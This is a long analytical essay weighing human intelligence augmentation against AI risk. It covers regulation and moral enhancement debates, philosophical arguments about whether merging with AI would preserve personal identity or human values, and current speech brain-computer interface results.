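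This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a shutdown before augmentation begins. A shutdown would make the race much easier by stopping large training runs, but it would be least effective against Blue research, where augmentation gives alignment the smallest advantage. Their plan therefore depends on how far people could get towards superintelligence with new ideas and modest computers during the several decades that augmentation might take.

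### Rules that fall behind

Governments could also avoid a catastrophe by forbidding dangerous research, but extra intelligence might do little to help them. They have enough ideas but need campaigners to explain the danger, officials with time to absorb it, and negotiators who are free to work on it. Most adults alive today would gain little from augmentation, so they would do this work at their present speed while the research they were trying to control got faster. Benson-Tilsen compares the result to tax evasion and media piracy. He suspects that beyond a rough threshold, researchers could outmanoeuvre their regulators.

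Values may be slow to change for the same reason. A researcher who already half believes her work is dangerous may need a sympathetic friend and time to imagine a different career, rather than a cleverer argument.

AI companies offer money and status, and they recruit successfully despite years of public warnings. A clever child who grows up hearing about both the danger and the salaries may well decide to work for one. The companies might also work faster if they feared that augmented people would soon replace them or shut them down. If most countries disapproved of augmentation, the governments that allowed it might be the ones most willing to ignore international rules on AI.

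In the first part of his essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that augmentation would strengthen regulation too, if it were widely available. Societies usually restrain a reckless minority because the majority is stronger, and a new technology upsets this mainly when only the minority has it. The argument works less well for reprogenetics than it would for a pill that everyone could take on the same day, because the people who benefit from reprogenetics are children. At 25, an augmented person is more likely to be writing software than running a government agency, so research might benefit a decade or two before regulation did.

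He also doubts that critics are sincere when they say society would use greater intelligence for bad ends, because he says anyone who really believed this ought to spend all their time trying to repair society. This is unfair. People can be right about a fault without devoting their careers to it, and they can think society is bad at restraining AI without thinking it misuses every kind of ability.

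### Whether society is adapted to present intelligence

Under the reversal test, anyone who opposes raising intelligence has to explain why its present level should happen to be the best one. *HIA and X-risk part 2* offers the explanation that society has adapted to people as they are.

Suppose an inspector visits a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. She is less expert than the scientists, but she can follow what they tell her and usually notices when it doesn't make sense. If everyone became less intelligent, the scientists would make more mistakes and she would miss more of them. If the scientists became far more intelligent and she did not, she could no longer tell whether they were mistaken, overconfident or lying. Since either change would make the laboratory more dangerous, the present level of intelligence is a local optimum. It is one because people designed the inspections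 around it, which is the kind of reason the test demands.

Bostrom and Ord considered a milder form of this objection, which they called the argument from transition costs. They replied that society would bear the costs once and enjoy the benefits permanently. They added that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and that parents already raise children who are cleverer than they are. Their reply handles the concern about schools well but the risk of extinction poorly, because a society that lost control of a dangerous technology during the transition would not survive to enjoy the permanent benefits.

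But the adaptation argument is about the speed of change, since the laboratory can hire cleverer inspectors if it has time. Bostrom and Ord imagine their story of the poisoned water and the gene therapy repeating many times, with people becoming a little cleverer each time. By the end they are far more intelligent than we are, and it is hard to name a step at which they should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. Institutions could keep up with a slow rise like this. Reprogenetics would take decades, but a first generation with IQs higher than anyone has ever had would still not be a small step.

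The argument also assumes that society now controls dangerous technology well enough for disruption to weaken that control. That may be true of nuclear materials, but it is less clearly true of AI, where the pauses of 2026 were decisions companies made about their own models. The adaptation argument shows that a person can oppose rapid augmentation without being biased towards the status quo. To show that augmentation would raise the risk, she would still have to argue that its disruption outweighs its help.

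Benson-Tilsen adds that nobody understands what extremely intelligent people would be like, and that most large changes to a working system are bad. Bostrom and Ord instead think uncertainty favours enhancement. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as literature, music or humour. But *Australopithecus* is extinct, so the example is less encouraging about what would happen to the tribe itself.

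### Capability without wisdom

Benson-Tilsen warns that augmentation could raise IQ without raising wisdom. He compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength. She would probably do little harm if she also gained an adult's self-control, but without it she could easily hurt someone. He thinks the imbalance is a real danger because it is hard to increase what nobody can measure, and IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom.

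The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a more general argument of this kind in 2008. It has five steps, which Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes in full. In shorter form, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows small groups and even individuals to harm millions.
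3. In a huge population, at least a few people will want to do so, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet bring about a moral improvement on that scale, or is likely to soon.
5. So faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse, until somebody can.

Their idea of moral improvement includes better education, but also drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. They thought such treatments should be compulsory if they ever became safe and effective.

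A few malicious people could pose a greater danger in a cleverer population. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would release a deadly germ if they could, and that making it takes an IQ of 145. Among 8 billion people, about 800 would want to do it, and on the usual bell curve about one of them would be able to. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, about 18 would be able to. If the police have a 90% chance of stopping each attacker, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 10% to about 85%. To keep it at 10%, the police would need a 99.4% chance of stopping each attacker. That would be a large improvement, though they might manage it because they would be cleverer too.

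John Harris, a British bioethicist, attacked the first step. Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007, and said that it was almost never possible to save as many lives as quickly. Harris called this absurd. In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people. Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save hundreds. Vaccination ended smallpox and will keep saving lives for as long as the disease stays away.

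Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that Schuringa could be a hero only because somebody else had brought a bomb. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd on any day, but most drivers never get a chance to save that many people. The campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, while terrorists could start an epidemic much sooner by releasing the virus in major airports. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. They also describe an "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. No rescue could do as much good, since the world might still end the next day in some other way.

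Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument here, but it doesn't settle whether augmentation is dangerous. Benson-Tilsen also believes that harming is easier than helping, but concludes that extra intelligence would mostly improve people's ability to help. Which conclusion follows depends on the kind of harm. Driving into a crowd takes no special intelligence, so augmentation would hardly make it more common. But almost no one today can design a new disease or a superintelligence, and greater intelligence could enable more people to do so. The worst dangers are mostly of this second kind, which makes Persson and Savulescu's conclusion harder to reject.

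Harris has stronger replies to the rest of the argument. Disasters can come from carelessness as well as malice, and he cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have global village idiots and that a single one might be too many. Making people cleverer might prevent careless mistakes that making them more altruistic would not. Cleverer people could also develop vaccines against engineered diseases or learn to deflect asteroids. While everyone waits for a moral treatment that may never arrive, people will keep dying from causes that faster science might have prevented.

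His point about carelessness applies particularly well to AI. Well-meaning developers could cause the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear by making a mistake, or by each assuming that a rival would be worse. A stronger sense of justice might make a developer less willing to risk other people's lives, but it wouldn't help her judge whether her machine was safe.

Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They had said only that it makes things worse in one respect, and they ask why people cannot pursue cognitive and moral enhancement together. They accept that moral enhancement may depend on cognitive enhancement. Fenton had already objected in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that a dramatic moral improvement might need the scientific progress that worried Persson and Savulescu. Gordon and Ragonese likewise argue in *Cognitive and Moral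 Enhancement* that delaying cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), doubt that the two aims can be separated at all, because helping someone to think well partly consists in bringing about certain moral goods.

Hardly anyone in this debate is calling for a halt to cognitive enhancement. Persson and Savulescu later suggested that technological progress has been harmful on balance since it first made Ultimate Harm possible, about half a century earlier, and will remain so until people can handle it responsibly. But they saw almost no chance of reversing it. If they are right that people need both cognitive and moral enhancement, the danger lies in the period when people have the first without the second. That period could be long, because geneticists already have scores that partly predict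 IQ, and nobody has a comparable score for wisdom.

A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* offered some evidence that high intelligence does not ensure good judgement. He estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, then lowered this to about 7.5 million after another reader pointed out that average scores differ between countries. Hardly any of them work on the risk from AI, and it is less plausible than it was ten years ago that they haven't heard of it. He concluded that intelligence does little to improve what he called strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, and that more intelligence might give humanity more and harder problems.

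Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence probably requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. A higher IQ would help people with those traits achieve much more, while others could partly make up for lacking them by being clever and working hard, but not very efficiently. This would make amplification valuable, but also make a good upbringing more important.

The reader's evidence is weaker than it looks. Most people, even very clever ones, work on whatever they trained for, and some of the 7.5 million have presumably thought about AI and decided that the danger is small. To learn whether intelligence makes people more likely to work on AI risk, one would have to compare the share of very clever people who do so with the share of everyone else. The share among very clever people might be much higher and still be tiny. If it were one in 10,000, a million more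 such people would add a hundred researchers on AI risk, and the AI companies could recruit from the other 999,900.

### What brain research could teach AI developers

Some kinds of augmentation require scientists to learn how the brain works, and AI developers can use the findings. Vinge noticed this in 1993, when he wrote that advances in AI would often help to amplify people, "and vice versa". He suggested building systems that were part machine and part living tissue, with the tissue supplying whatever engineers didn't yet understand well enough to build. Engineers who studied such a system might soon learn to build one without the tissue.

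In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom warned that a project to emulate human brains could produce a brain-inspired AI first, without the human values that made emulation attractive. Emulating a particular person requires an accurate copy of her whole brain, whereas building a brain-inspired AI may require only a few of the principles by which brains learn, combined with ordinary software. Even if emulation came first, the emulated people might go on to build AI, and humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. However, the first transition might make the second safer if fast, careful emulated minds used the time to solve alignment.

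Discoveries about the brain may also help capabilities more than alignment. Benson-Tilsen argues that a new fact about how neurons learn is fairly likely to help somebody build a mind of some sort, but less likely to help them build a safe one, because that is a much narrower target.

The danger varies a lot between methods, and this objection applies mainly to Kurzweil's merge and to emulation. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor requires engineers to know which brain signals accompany which intended movements, but not how people reason. The merge would require them to know how to put a thought into a brain, which would be very useful to anyone designing an artificial brain. Reprogenetics, the method Benson-Tilsen prefers, carries almost no such risk because it does not depend on understanding the brain.

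The size of this risk also depends on how AI develops. Developers have come this far without copying brains, and if their present approach is enough to reach superintelligence, brain research will add little to the danger. But if that approach stalls, a principle borrowed from neuroscience might give companies what they need to continue.

### Vinge's doubts about amplified people

Vinge admitted that some of his own suggestions for amplifying people were "a little scary on their face". His main doubt was that evolution has left people inclined to see competition as deadly. He thought this view was partly out of date, because losers today can copy the winners' methods or work for them. An amplified person would still have the old instinct and would be much better able to act on it.

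This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that augmented humans would come "pre-aligned", because they would inherit human envy and ambition as well as kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares propose choosing kind people and proceeding slowly, which might work for a small group of adult volunteers. Benson-Tilsen can't rely on these safeguards, having assumed open access and wanting to begin with embryos.

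Vinge also thought that a superhuman machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. If a large enough gap in intelligence makes obedience unlikely, amplified humans wouldn't be our tools either. They would need another reason to look after everyone else's interests, most obviously fellow-feeling. Vinge argued that a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to grow to avoid repeating itself, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could then have for the person it had originally been. A mind that had lost sympathy with its former self would probably have little left for strangers.

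Bostrom and Ord are less worried about growth. They point out that children's minds also change enormously and that nobody thinks it is bad for children to grow up. Most people stay fond of their parents after surpassing them in ability, but the two are still roughly similar, so they can argue with each other and sometimes change each other's minds. The gap Vinge had in mind is more like the one between a person and a dog, and people make the important decisions for their dogs even when they are very fond of them.

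## The case that merging would not preserve us

Some critics would object to merging even if it worked, no AI turned hostile, and the merged people ran the world wisely. They doubt that any of us would survive the merge.

Whether they are right depends on what has to survive: the particular person who has the operation, the things human beings care about, or the species *Homo sapiens*. One of these can survive without the others. A plague that spared a few thousand people would kill almost everyone but leave the species and its values. A woman whose mind ran on a computer might love her children exactly as before, although she no longer belonged to any biological species.

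### The person who merges

The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in her 2019 book *Artificial You* that merging with AI might kill the person who does it. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which over five years moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has some essential properties, which she cannot lose without ceasing to exist.
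2. Merge might remove one of them.
3. If it did, the customer would not become superintelligent. She would die, and somebody else would have her memories.
4. Philosophers disagree about which properties are essential, and no experiment seems able to settle the matter.
5. So nobody can buy Merge knowing that she will survive it.

Turner and Schneider call knowingly giving up an essential property "tantamount to suicide". They do not claim to know that Merge would have this effect.

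Consider Ana, a cellist of thirty-five. Tiny robots enter her brain, and each attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, and takes its place. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so to finish in five years the robots would have to replace about 545 every second. Ana notices nothing. She goes on playing, sleeping and arguing with her brother, and at the end her head contains chips that do exactly what her neurons did. Then the manufacturer starts upgrading the chips. They get faster, her memory becomes perfect, and eventually her interests change. The main theories of personal identity disagree about when, if ever, she is lost:

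| Theory | Ana survives as long as | When chips replace her neurons | When the chips improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based | enough of her living brain survives | she dies somewhere along the way | she is already dead |
| Soul | her soul stays with her | nobody can tell | nobody can tell |
| Psychological continuity | her memories, beliefs and character carry over | no loss, if the chips are conscious | a loss, if the changes are drastic |
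| Narrative | she can also tell her life as one story | no loss, if the chips are conscious | a loss, if the chips compose the story for her |
| Closest continuer | somebody is close enough to her and nobody is closer | no loss, unless she has a rival | a loss, if the result is too unlike her |
| No self | (there was never a self) | nothing to lose | nothing to lose |

Several of these verdicts assume that a brain made of chips would be conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that it would. If Ana's consciousness did not last through the replacement, it must have either vanished suddenly or faded. A sudden end would mean that swapping one neuron, or part of one, had ended all of her rich conscious experience, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, then halfway through she might be seeing in black and white while sincerely describing the red of the curtains, because the chips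 make her say whatever her neurons would have. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone who functions normally could be so wrong about her own experience. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, are about that wrong, but unlike Ana they do not function normally and walk into furniture.

Schneider hopes to get more direct evidence from a "chip test", in which surgeons replace some of the tissue that supports consciousness with a chip and then ask the patient whether any part of her experience has gone. The test could expose a bad chip, but a perfect imitation would produce the same answers whether or not it was conscious, so the test can't rule out the possibility that worries Ana most.

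Even a conscious chip brain might not be Ana. If she had a twin who matched her molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same kind of experiences, but Ana would still die if she were shot. Chalmers also imagines a scanner that uploads a man called Dave without harming him. The man who walks out of the laboratory seems to be Dave, and the digital version seems to be a copy. If the copy isn't Dave while the man is alive, it is hard to see how killing the man could turn it into him. Supporters of the closest-continuer theory accept that it could, which makes a person's survival depend on whether a rival candidate exists elsewhere. Chalmers leans towards thinking he would survive such an upload, but says he would hesitate before undergoing one that destroyed his brain.

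Gradual replacement looks safer, because there are never two Anas. Chalmers's 2010 paper on the Singularity includes the argument that if surgeons replace 1% of a brain each month and the patient survives each operation, she survives all hundred. But similar reasoning would imply that Ana survives any change made in small enough steps. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his cells until the person on the table was a replica of Greta Garbo, with none of his memories. No single step seems to end his existence, yet he would not survive them all. Ana's upgrades resemble this case more than the replacement of her neurons does, since the replacement leaves her mind as it was. So even if she survives gradual replacement, she might not survive gradual upgrades.

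Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. In one of his thought experiments, surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other, so he no longer exists. But this is hardly as bad as ordinary death, since both patients have everything he cared about in surviving. He thought it matters only that later people have enough of his memories, intentions and character, which they can have to different degrees. On this view, Ana loses nothing important when chips replace her neurons. Once the upgrades begin, she loses a little at a time, and there may be no fact about which day she ceases to exist.

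Parfit's view is less comforting to transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses it to argue against them. They think they could become posthuman because they regard a person as a pattern, which chips could carry as well as neurons. But if Parfit is right, a person who is only a pattern has no special reason to want to exist in the future. This is a serious problem for someone like Kurzweil, who hopes to live forever. It matters less to Ana if what she wants is for somebody to go on playing the cello her way and looking after her brother.

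Schneider calls the pattern view "patternism", and *Artificial You*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, mentions her worry about duplicates. If Ana is a pattern, then two computers running it, one in Lisbon and one in Lima, would both be Ana. Turner and Schneider add that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind acts at a particular time and place. *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) likewise argues that a person could be uploaded only if she were abstract, in which case there could be many of her, just as there can be many copies of a book.

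An advocate of merging can reply that Ana is the running of the program, which does happen somewhere and have effects. This seems a good answer while the chips stay in her head. It is a worse answer for a move to the cloud, because stopping a process in one place and starting a similar one in another doesn't obviously move anything.

Ana could treat the disagreement as a surgical risk. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the brain-based theory is true, then by her own estimate replacing her neurons has at least a 30% chance of killing her. She might accept that risk if she were dying, but not if she were healthy. Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" and advise people to use implants to supplement living brain tissue, not replace it. They also want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity, as drug companies disclose side effects.

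Supplements might still add up to a loss of identity. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes someone who adds a memory chip, then an internet connection years later, and then one enhancement after another. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" If Chalmers is right that the biological core would eventually have to go, the cautious approach most likely to preserve Ana is also the least likely to let her keep up.

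### Values after radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), worries less about whether Ana would exist than about whether she would still care about anything she cares about now. He accepts moderate enhancement, such as genes that let an ordinary person run like today's best athletes. He rejects radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what is possible for any human, because he thinks some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not another.

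Bronstein (2010) reports in *Book review* that Agar sees no evidence that posthumans would share our values, relationships or culture, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to create them. Bostrom, by contrast, expects posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics. Bronstein sides with Agar, remarking that few humans much enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair, as our ape relatives do.

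The upgraded Ana might predict every note of a Bach suite and find the piece as dull as a nursery rhyme. She would not miss Bach, because she would no longer care about him. Agar calls a change transformative if it gives someone good reason to evaluate her experiences and achievements quite differently afterwards. Ana may be glad of a decision that was wrong by the standards she had when she made it, so her satisfaction is poor evidence that she chose well.

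In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) doubts that Agar can rely on values shared by the whole species. People will always disagree about much of what makes life good, and many of them resent human limits, so a wish to be more than human may itself be a human value. But Blackford thinks Agar's point about transformation is a real difficulty even without the claim about species.

The difficulty grows when an augmented mind can revise itself repeatedly. Value drift is the gradual change in a mind's aims through revisions that may each seem reasonable at the time. If each revision kept 99% of what remained of Ana's present concerns, she would have about 37% of them after a hundred revisions and less than 1% after five hundred.

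Suppose that along the way she stops visiting her brother. She tells him that she has found something more worthwhile, which she can't explain in terms he would understand. Perhaps she has outgrown their old life together. Or perhaps an upgrade has damaged her capacity for affection, and she is intelligent enough to find convincing excuses. She would tell him the same thing in either case. He can't check her reasoning, and she can check it only with the mind that may have been damaged.

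He might learn something from other people. If augmented people from very different cultures, using different devices, arrived at the same new values, that would be some evidence that they had discovered something. If they used the same company's chip, their agreement might only reflect how the company had built it. Someone slightly less augmented than Ana might also follow her reasons and explain some of them to someone less augmented still. But a little can be lost at each step, as it is when Ana revises herself.

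Transhumanists reply that education, parenthood, the army and first jobs change people's values all the time, and that people mostly don't regard this as a tragedy. Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Values*, treats new values as part of the purpose, because he thinks values beyond the present human ones could make lives better. Blackford points out that if our ancestors had foreseen some changes we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war, they might have prevented them. Staying the same also has drawbacks, since people are near their physical and mental peak for only about two decades and then decline for the rest of their lives.

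This reply shows that changing one's values need not be a disaster. It doesn't show how to recognize a disastrous change, since we approve of our ancestors' changes by the standards those changes gave us. Blackford also sees an important difference between education and radical enhancement. A medical student has met doctors and can see roughly what the training does to people, but nobody has met a radically enhanced person. He compares the choice to a high-risk, open-ended adventure and takes this as a reason to go slowly.

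Values can disappear even if no individual changes her mind. Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) considers uploaded people who can copy themselves. Two groups of them might both earn money by working and spend it on computers to run more copies. If members of one group work all the time, while members of the other spend a tenth of their time on music, friendship and jokes, the second group will grow at nine-tenths the rate of the first. If the hard-working group doubles every year and the groups start out equal, it will outnumber the other by 32 to 1 after fifty years. After a hundred years, only about one person in a thousand will spend any time on music, friendship or jokes, though nobody will have given them up.

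Bostrom also describes a worse possibility, in which uploaded people replace parts of their minds with standard modules bought from specialists because the modules do the work better. If they continued, the economy could end up full of brilliant activity with nobody conscious in it. He thought only global coordination, possibly through a world government, could prevent such outcomes.

Bostrom doubted that we can count on music and friendship to survive this competition. They survived human evolution, perhaps because they are more useful than they look, but the conditions that made them useful might not last. His argument is weaker for people who keep their biological brains, since they can't copy themselves quickly. It applies fully to people like Ana after the replacement, and even a perfect solution to the problem of personal identity would not help them.

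### The human species

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that what Altman considers a good outcome would mean the end of humanity. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading our brains into the cloud, and that he would love it. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that uploaded people would be a new species, "digital posthumans", because they would have no bodies, would never age and could swap memories at will. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* more bluntly calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", someone who thinks that posthumans should replace humanity. It argues that the merge he offers as a way to avoid extinction would itself be extinction.

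Altman has also described much milder merges, including close friendship with a chatbot. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres sees the statement as an attempt to calm the public. Torres may be right, but it is unfair to treat the most extreme merge as the only one Altman could mean.

Altman said that any version without a merge would lead to conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was describing a world in which nobody merges, so Truthdig is also wrong to claim that, by his account, people who refuse to merge will become slaves. People who refuse might still do badly in a world where others have merged, and Torres's doubt that rich owners would let everyone in is reasonable. Bronstein makes a similar point about people too poor to avoid malaria, who would have no choice between enhancement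 and staying as they are.

A species can die out and leave no descendants, as the dodo did, or it can disappear because its descendants have changed so much that they count as another species. Biologists call the second case pseudoextinction. If everyone merged willingly and lived on, *Homo sapiens* might end this way without anyone dying early. Blackford says that such a transformation is not the same as death, and calls it the end of our beginning. He could be right about the species even if the brain-based theory is right about its members, in which case several billion people would die in the transformation without anyone noticing.

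It is also unclear when the species would end. Agar uses the usual biological definition of a species as a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Ana, whose head is full of chips but whose body is otherwise ordinary, could still have a baby with an unaugmented man. She is therefore still human by this definition, although she is dead according to the brain-based theory, and Agar might say that she has lost everything human worth having. An upload without a body would no longer belong to the species, even if she remained the same person and still loved Bach.

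Belonging to the species seems to matter less than what usually comes with it. Blackford sees no duty to remain human, but he wants to protect the sympathy people spontaneously feel for one another, because without it humans and posthumans might stop cooperating. Agar fears that posthumans would treat ordinary people merely as a means. For instance, posthumans with thousands of years left to live would have a strong motive to test medicines on people who have only decades left.

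Advocates can also say that posthumans would be our descendants, and that people have never required their descendants to resemble them. If nearly everyone wanted such children, it would be odd to forbid them for the sake of a biological category. But this reply depends on people choosing to have them. Torres and Truthdig both say that most people would not, though neither gives survey evidence.

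### Consent across generations

Ana can agree to the operation if someone explains the risks, including the risk that she will not survive it, but her great-grandchildren can't agree to anything she does now. That alone isn't enough reason to forbid her from acting, since every generation makes permanent choices for later ones. The first farmers fed populations too large to go back to hunting, and nobody could have asked their descendants whether they agreed.

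Refusing to act also affects later people. Blackford mentions the philosopher Jonathan Glover's suggestion that human intelligence may be too limited to understand the universe, and that our descendants might thank us for raising the limit. Anyone who dies of old age while others deliberate also suffers a permanent loss. But if one generation waits, the next can usually still go ahead, whereas giving up biological life may be irreversible. Waiting doesn't keep that choice open if some other disaster destroys everyone's options in the meantime, so people who expect such a disaster have a better case for taking a permanent step early.

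Methods of augmentation differ in how easily later generations could reverse them. A child can't undo her parents' choice of genes, but if they chose only variants that ordinary people already carry, her own children or grandchildren could have ordinary genes again. A world of uploads could store human DNA and grow new bodies from it, but there might be nobody left who had lived in a human body. The first children grown this way would then have no human parents to learn from, the reverse of Blackford's problem of missing role models.

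Blackford recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with repeated chances to review the results and decide whether to continue. This seems the best available answer, but value drift weakens it, because each step would alter the values of the people deciding on the next one. Their judgment would be more credible if some of them had declined the previous step and still had the power to object. That requires a substantial number of people to remain unaugmented, generation after generation, even when refusing puts them at a disadvantage.

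## What brain interfaces can do, and whether bandwidth is the limit

Ana's operation is a thought experiment. Existing brain implants do something more modest, such as letting a paralysed man type or move a cursor. Advocates of merging see these devices as the first generation of a link that will one day carry thoughts. Their hope depends on engineers making the link much faster and getting it to work in both directions. It also depends on the slowness of speech, typing and reading being what stops people from thinking as well as AI. There is good evidence that engineers are getting better at reading from the brain, but much less evidence that the other conditions can be met.

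### From spikes to sentences

Neurons signal by firing voltage spikes that each last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode inside the cortex can pick up spikes from the neurons around it. Electrodes on the surface of the brain pick up field potentials, which blend the activity of many neurons, and a headset picks up an even more blurred version through the skull.

The best-documented speech implant belongs to a man known as T15, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how it turns his attempts to speak into text:

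1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes sit in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Each electrode takes 30,000 readings a second.
2. A computer counts a spike whenever the voltage at an electrode crosses a threshold, and also measures the power of the signal. This gives two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all, every 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of the 39 sounds of American English he is trying to make, or whether he is silent.
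4. Language software looks for the likeliest words to fit those sounds, from a vocabulary of 125,000. A large language model then ranks the candidate sentences.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them aloud.

To train the network, the researchers asked T15 to repeat sentences from a screen, so they knew what he was trying to say while they recorded. The network learned which patterns of activity go with which sounds, without anyone having to understand how his brain composes a sentence. Because the signals drift from day to day, the software keeps retraining itself in the background. His cursor works on the same principle, with a second network turning imagined hand movements into a direction and a speed.

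The language software corrects many errors, but those it misses can still read fluently. One decoded sentence, which T15 marked as only "mostly correct", was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A stranger could not tell which words were his. AI therefore already plays a small part in composing what he says, though he sees the result and can correct it.

### Why writing to the brain is harder

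A decoder needs only a reliable correlation between brain activity and words, but to put a thought into a brain, an engineer has to know which activity produces the thought and doesn't just accompany it. Similarly, someone who watches an office building at night might learn that lights on the fourth floor mean a product launch is coming, but she could not launch a product by switching on the lights.

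Suppose someone wants to use a brain interface to give a doctor the idea of checking a patient's kidneys. They would need to know which of the doctor's neurons take part in that idea and when each one fires, and nobody knows this for any idea. The pattern would presumably differ in another doctor, who learned about kidneys from different books and patients. Electrical stimulation is also imprecise, because a current usually activates many neurons around the electrode, including some with unrelated functions.

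Training software to find the right stimulation pattern would be slow, because the doctor would have to describe what each burst made her think. When T15 reads prompts from a screen, by contrast, each prompt supplies the correct answer. Benson-Tilsen points out another difficulty in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. Neurons that connect naturally also regulate each other, and electrodes would not carry these regulatory signals, which might matter for learning.

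Engineers have had success with sending signals to the senses. A cochlear implant turns sound into pulses on the hearing nerve, whose fibres lie in order of pitch, and the brain learns to interpret the crude signal. But the user still has to understand what she hears, whereas Kurzweil's merge would deliver the understanding itself. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) set out five levels of progress: commands, language, meaning, scenarios and a two-way exchange of thoughts. Even though several of them work for a company called Uploading Inc, they present the last level as only a prospect.

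### What people have done with implants

In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* that an implant had decoded one person's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record. The participant had ALS and could no longer speak intelligibly. The system got 23.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 9.1% wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. The same year, Metzger and colleagues used a grid of electrodes on the surface of another participant's brain. They reached a median of 78 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary and got 25.5% of words wrong, according to the review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

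Error rates like these make conversation hard. If a system gets a quarter of its words wrong and the errors fall at random, only about one ten-word sentence in eighteen has no errors. At an error rate of 1%, nine in ten have none.

T15's implant comes close to that under good conditions. Card and colleagues described an earlier version in 2024, in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, and by 2026 they had reported nearly two years of results, including more than 3,800 hours of use at home. When T15 repeated prompted sentences aloud as best he could, the system got more than 99% of the words right, at about 31 words a minute. In daily use he averaged 56 words a minute, mostly by moving his face silently. He rated 53% of his sentences in daily use completely correct, fixed another 13%, and rated 26% mostly correct.

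Without the implant, he could speak through expert interpreters at 6.8 words a minute or type with a head-controlled mouse at 6.3. With it, he has kept a full-time job. But this is only one case, and wires run through his skin to a cart of computers that his carers spend about 20 minutes setting up each day.

Other implants decode attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that two people tried one at home, and the faster reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. This participant had a spinal cord injury but could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. At a normal conversational speed of about 160 words a minute, speaking would be roughly seven times as fast as the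 implant.

Decoding inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, sounds closest to reading thoughts. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked people with brain implants to imagine saying sentences without trying to move. The system got 14% to 33% of the words wrong for three participants using a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong for the two of them who also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary. Imagining words produced much the same patterns of brain activity as trying to say them, but weaker.

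Kunz and colleagues also looked for words they hadn't asked participants to imagine. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the numbers the software decoded tended to rise, which suggests it picked up silent counting. But when they asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. So current implants can often recover sentences that someone deliberately says in their head, and fragments of other inner speech, but not a free train of thought.

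Some systems produce a voice directly instead of text. In one such study from 2025, described in the same 2026 review, listeners picked the right sentence from six options 94% of the time. When listeners had to write down what they heard without any options, the median error rate was 44%. Yang and colleagues are right not to pool scores from different kinds of test.

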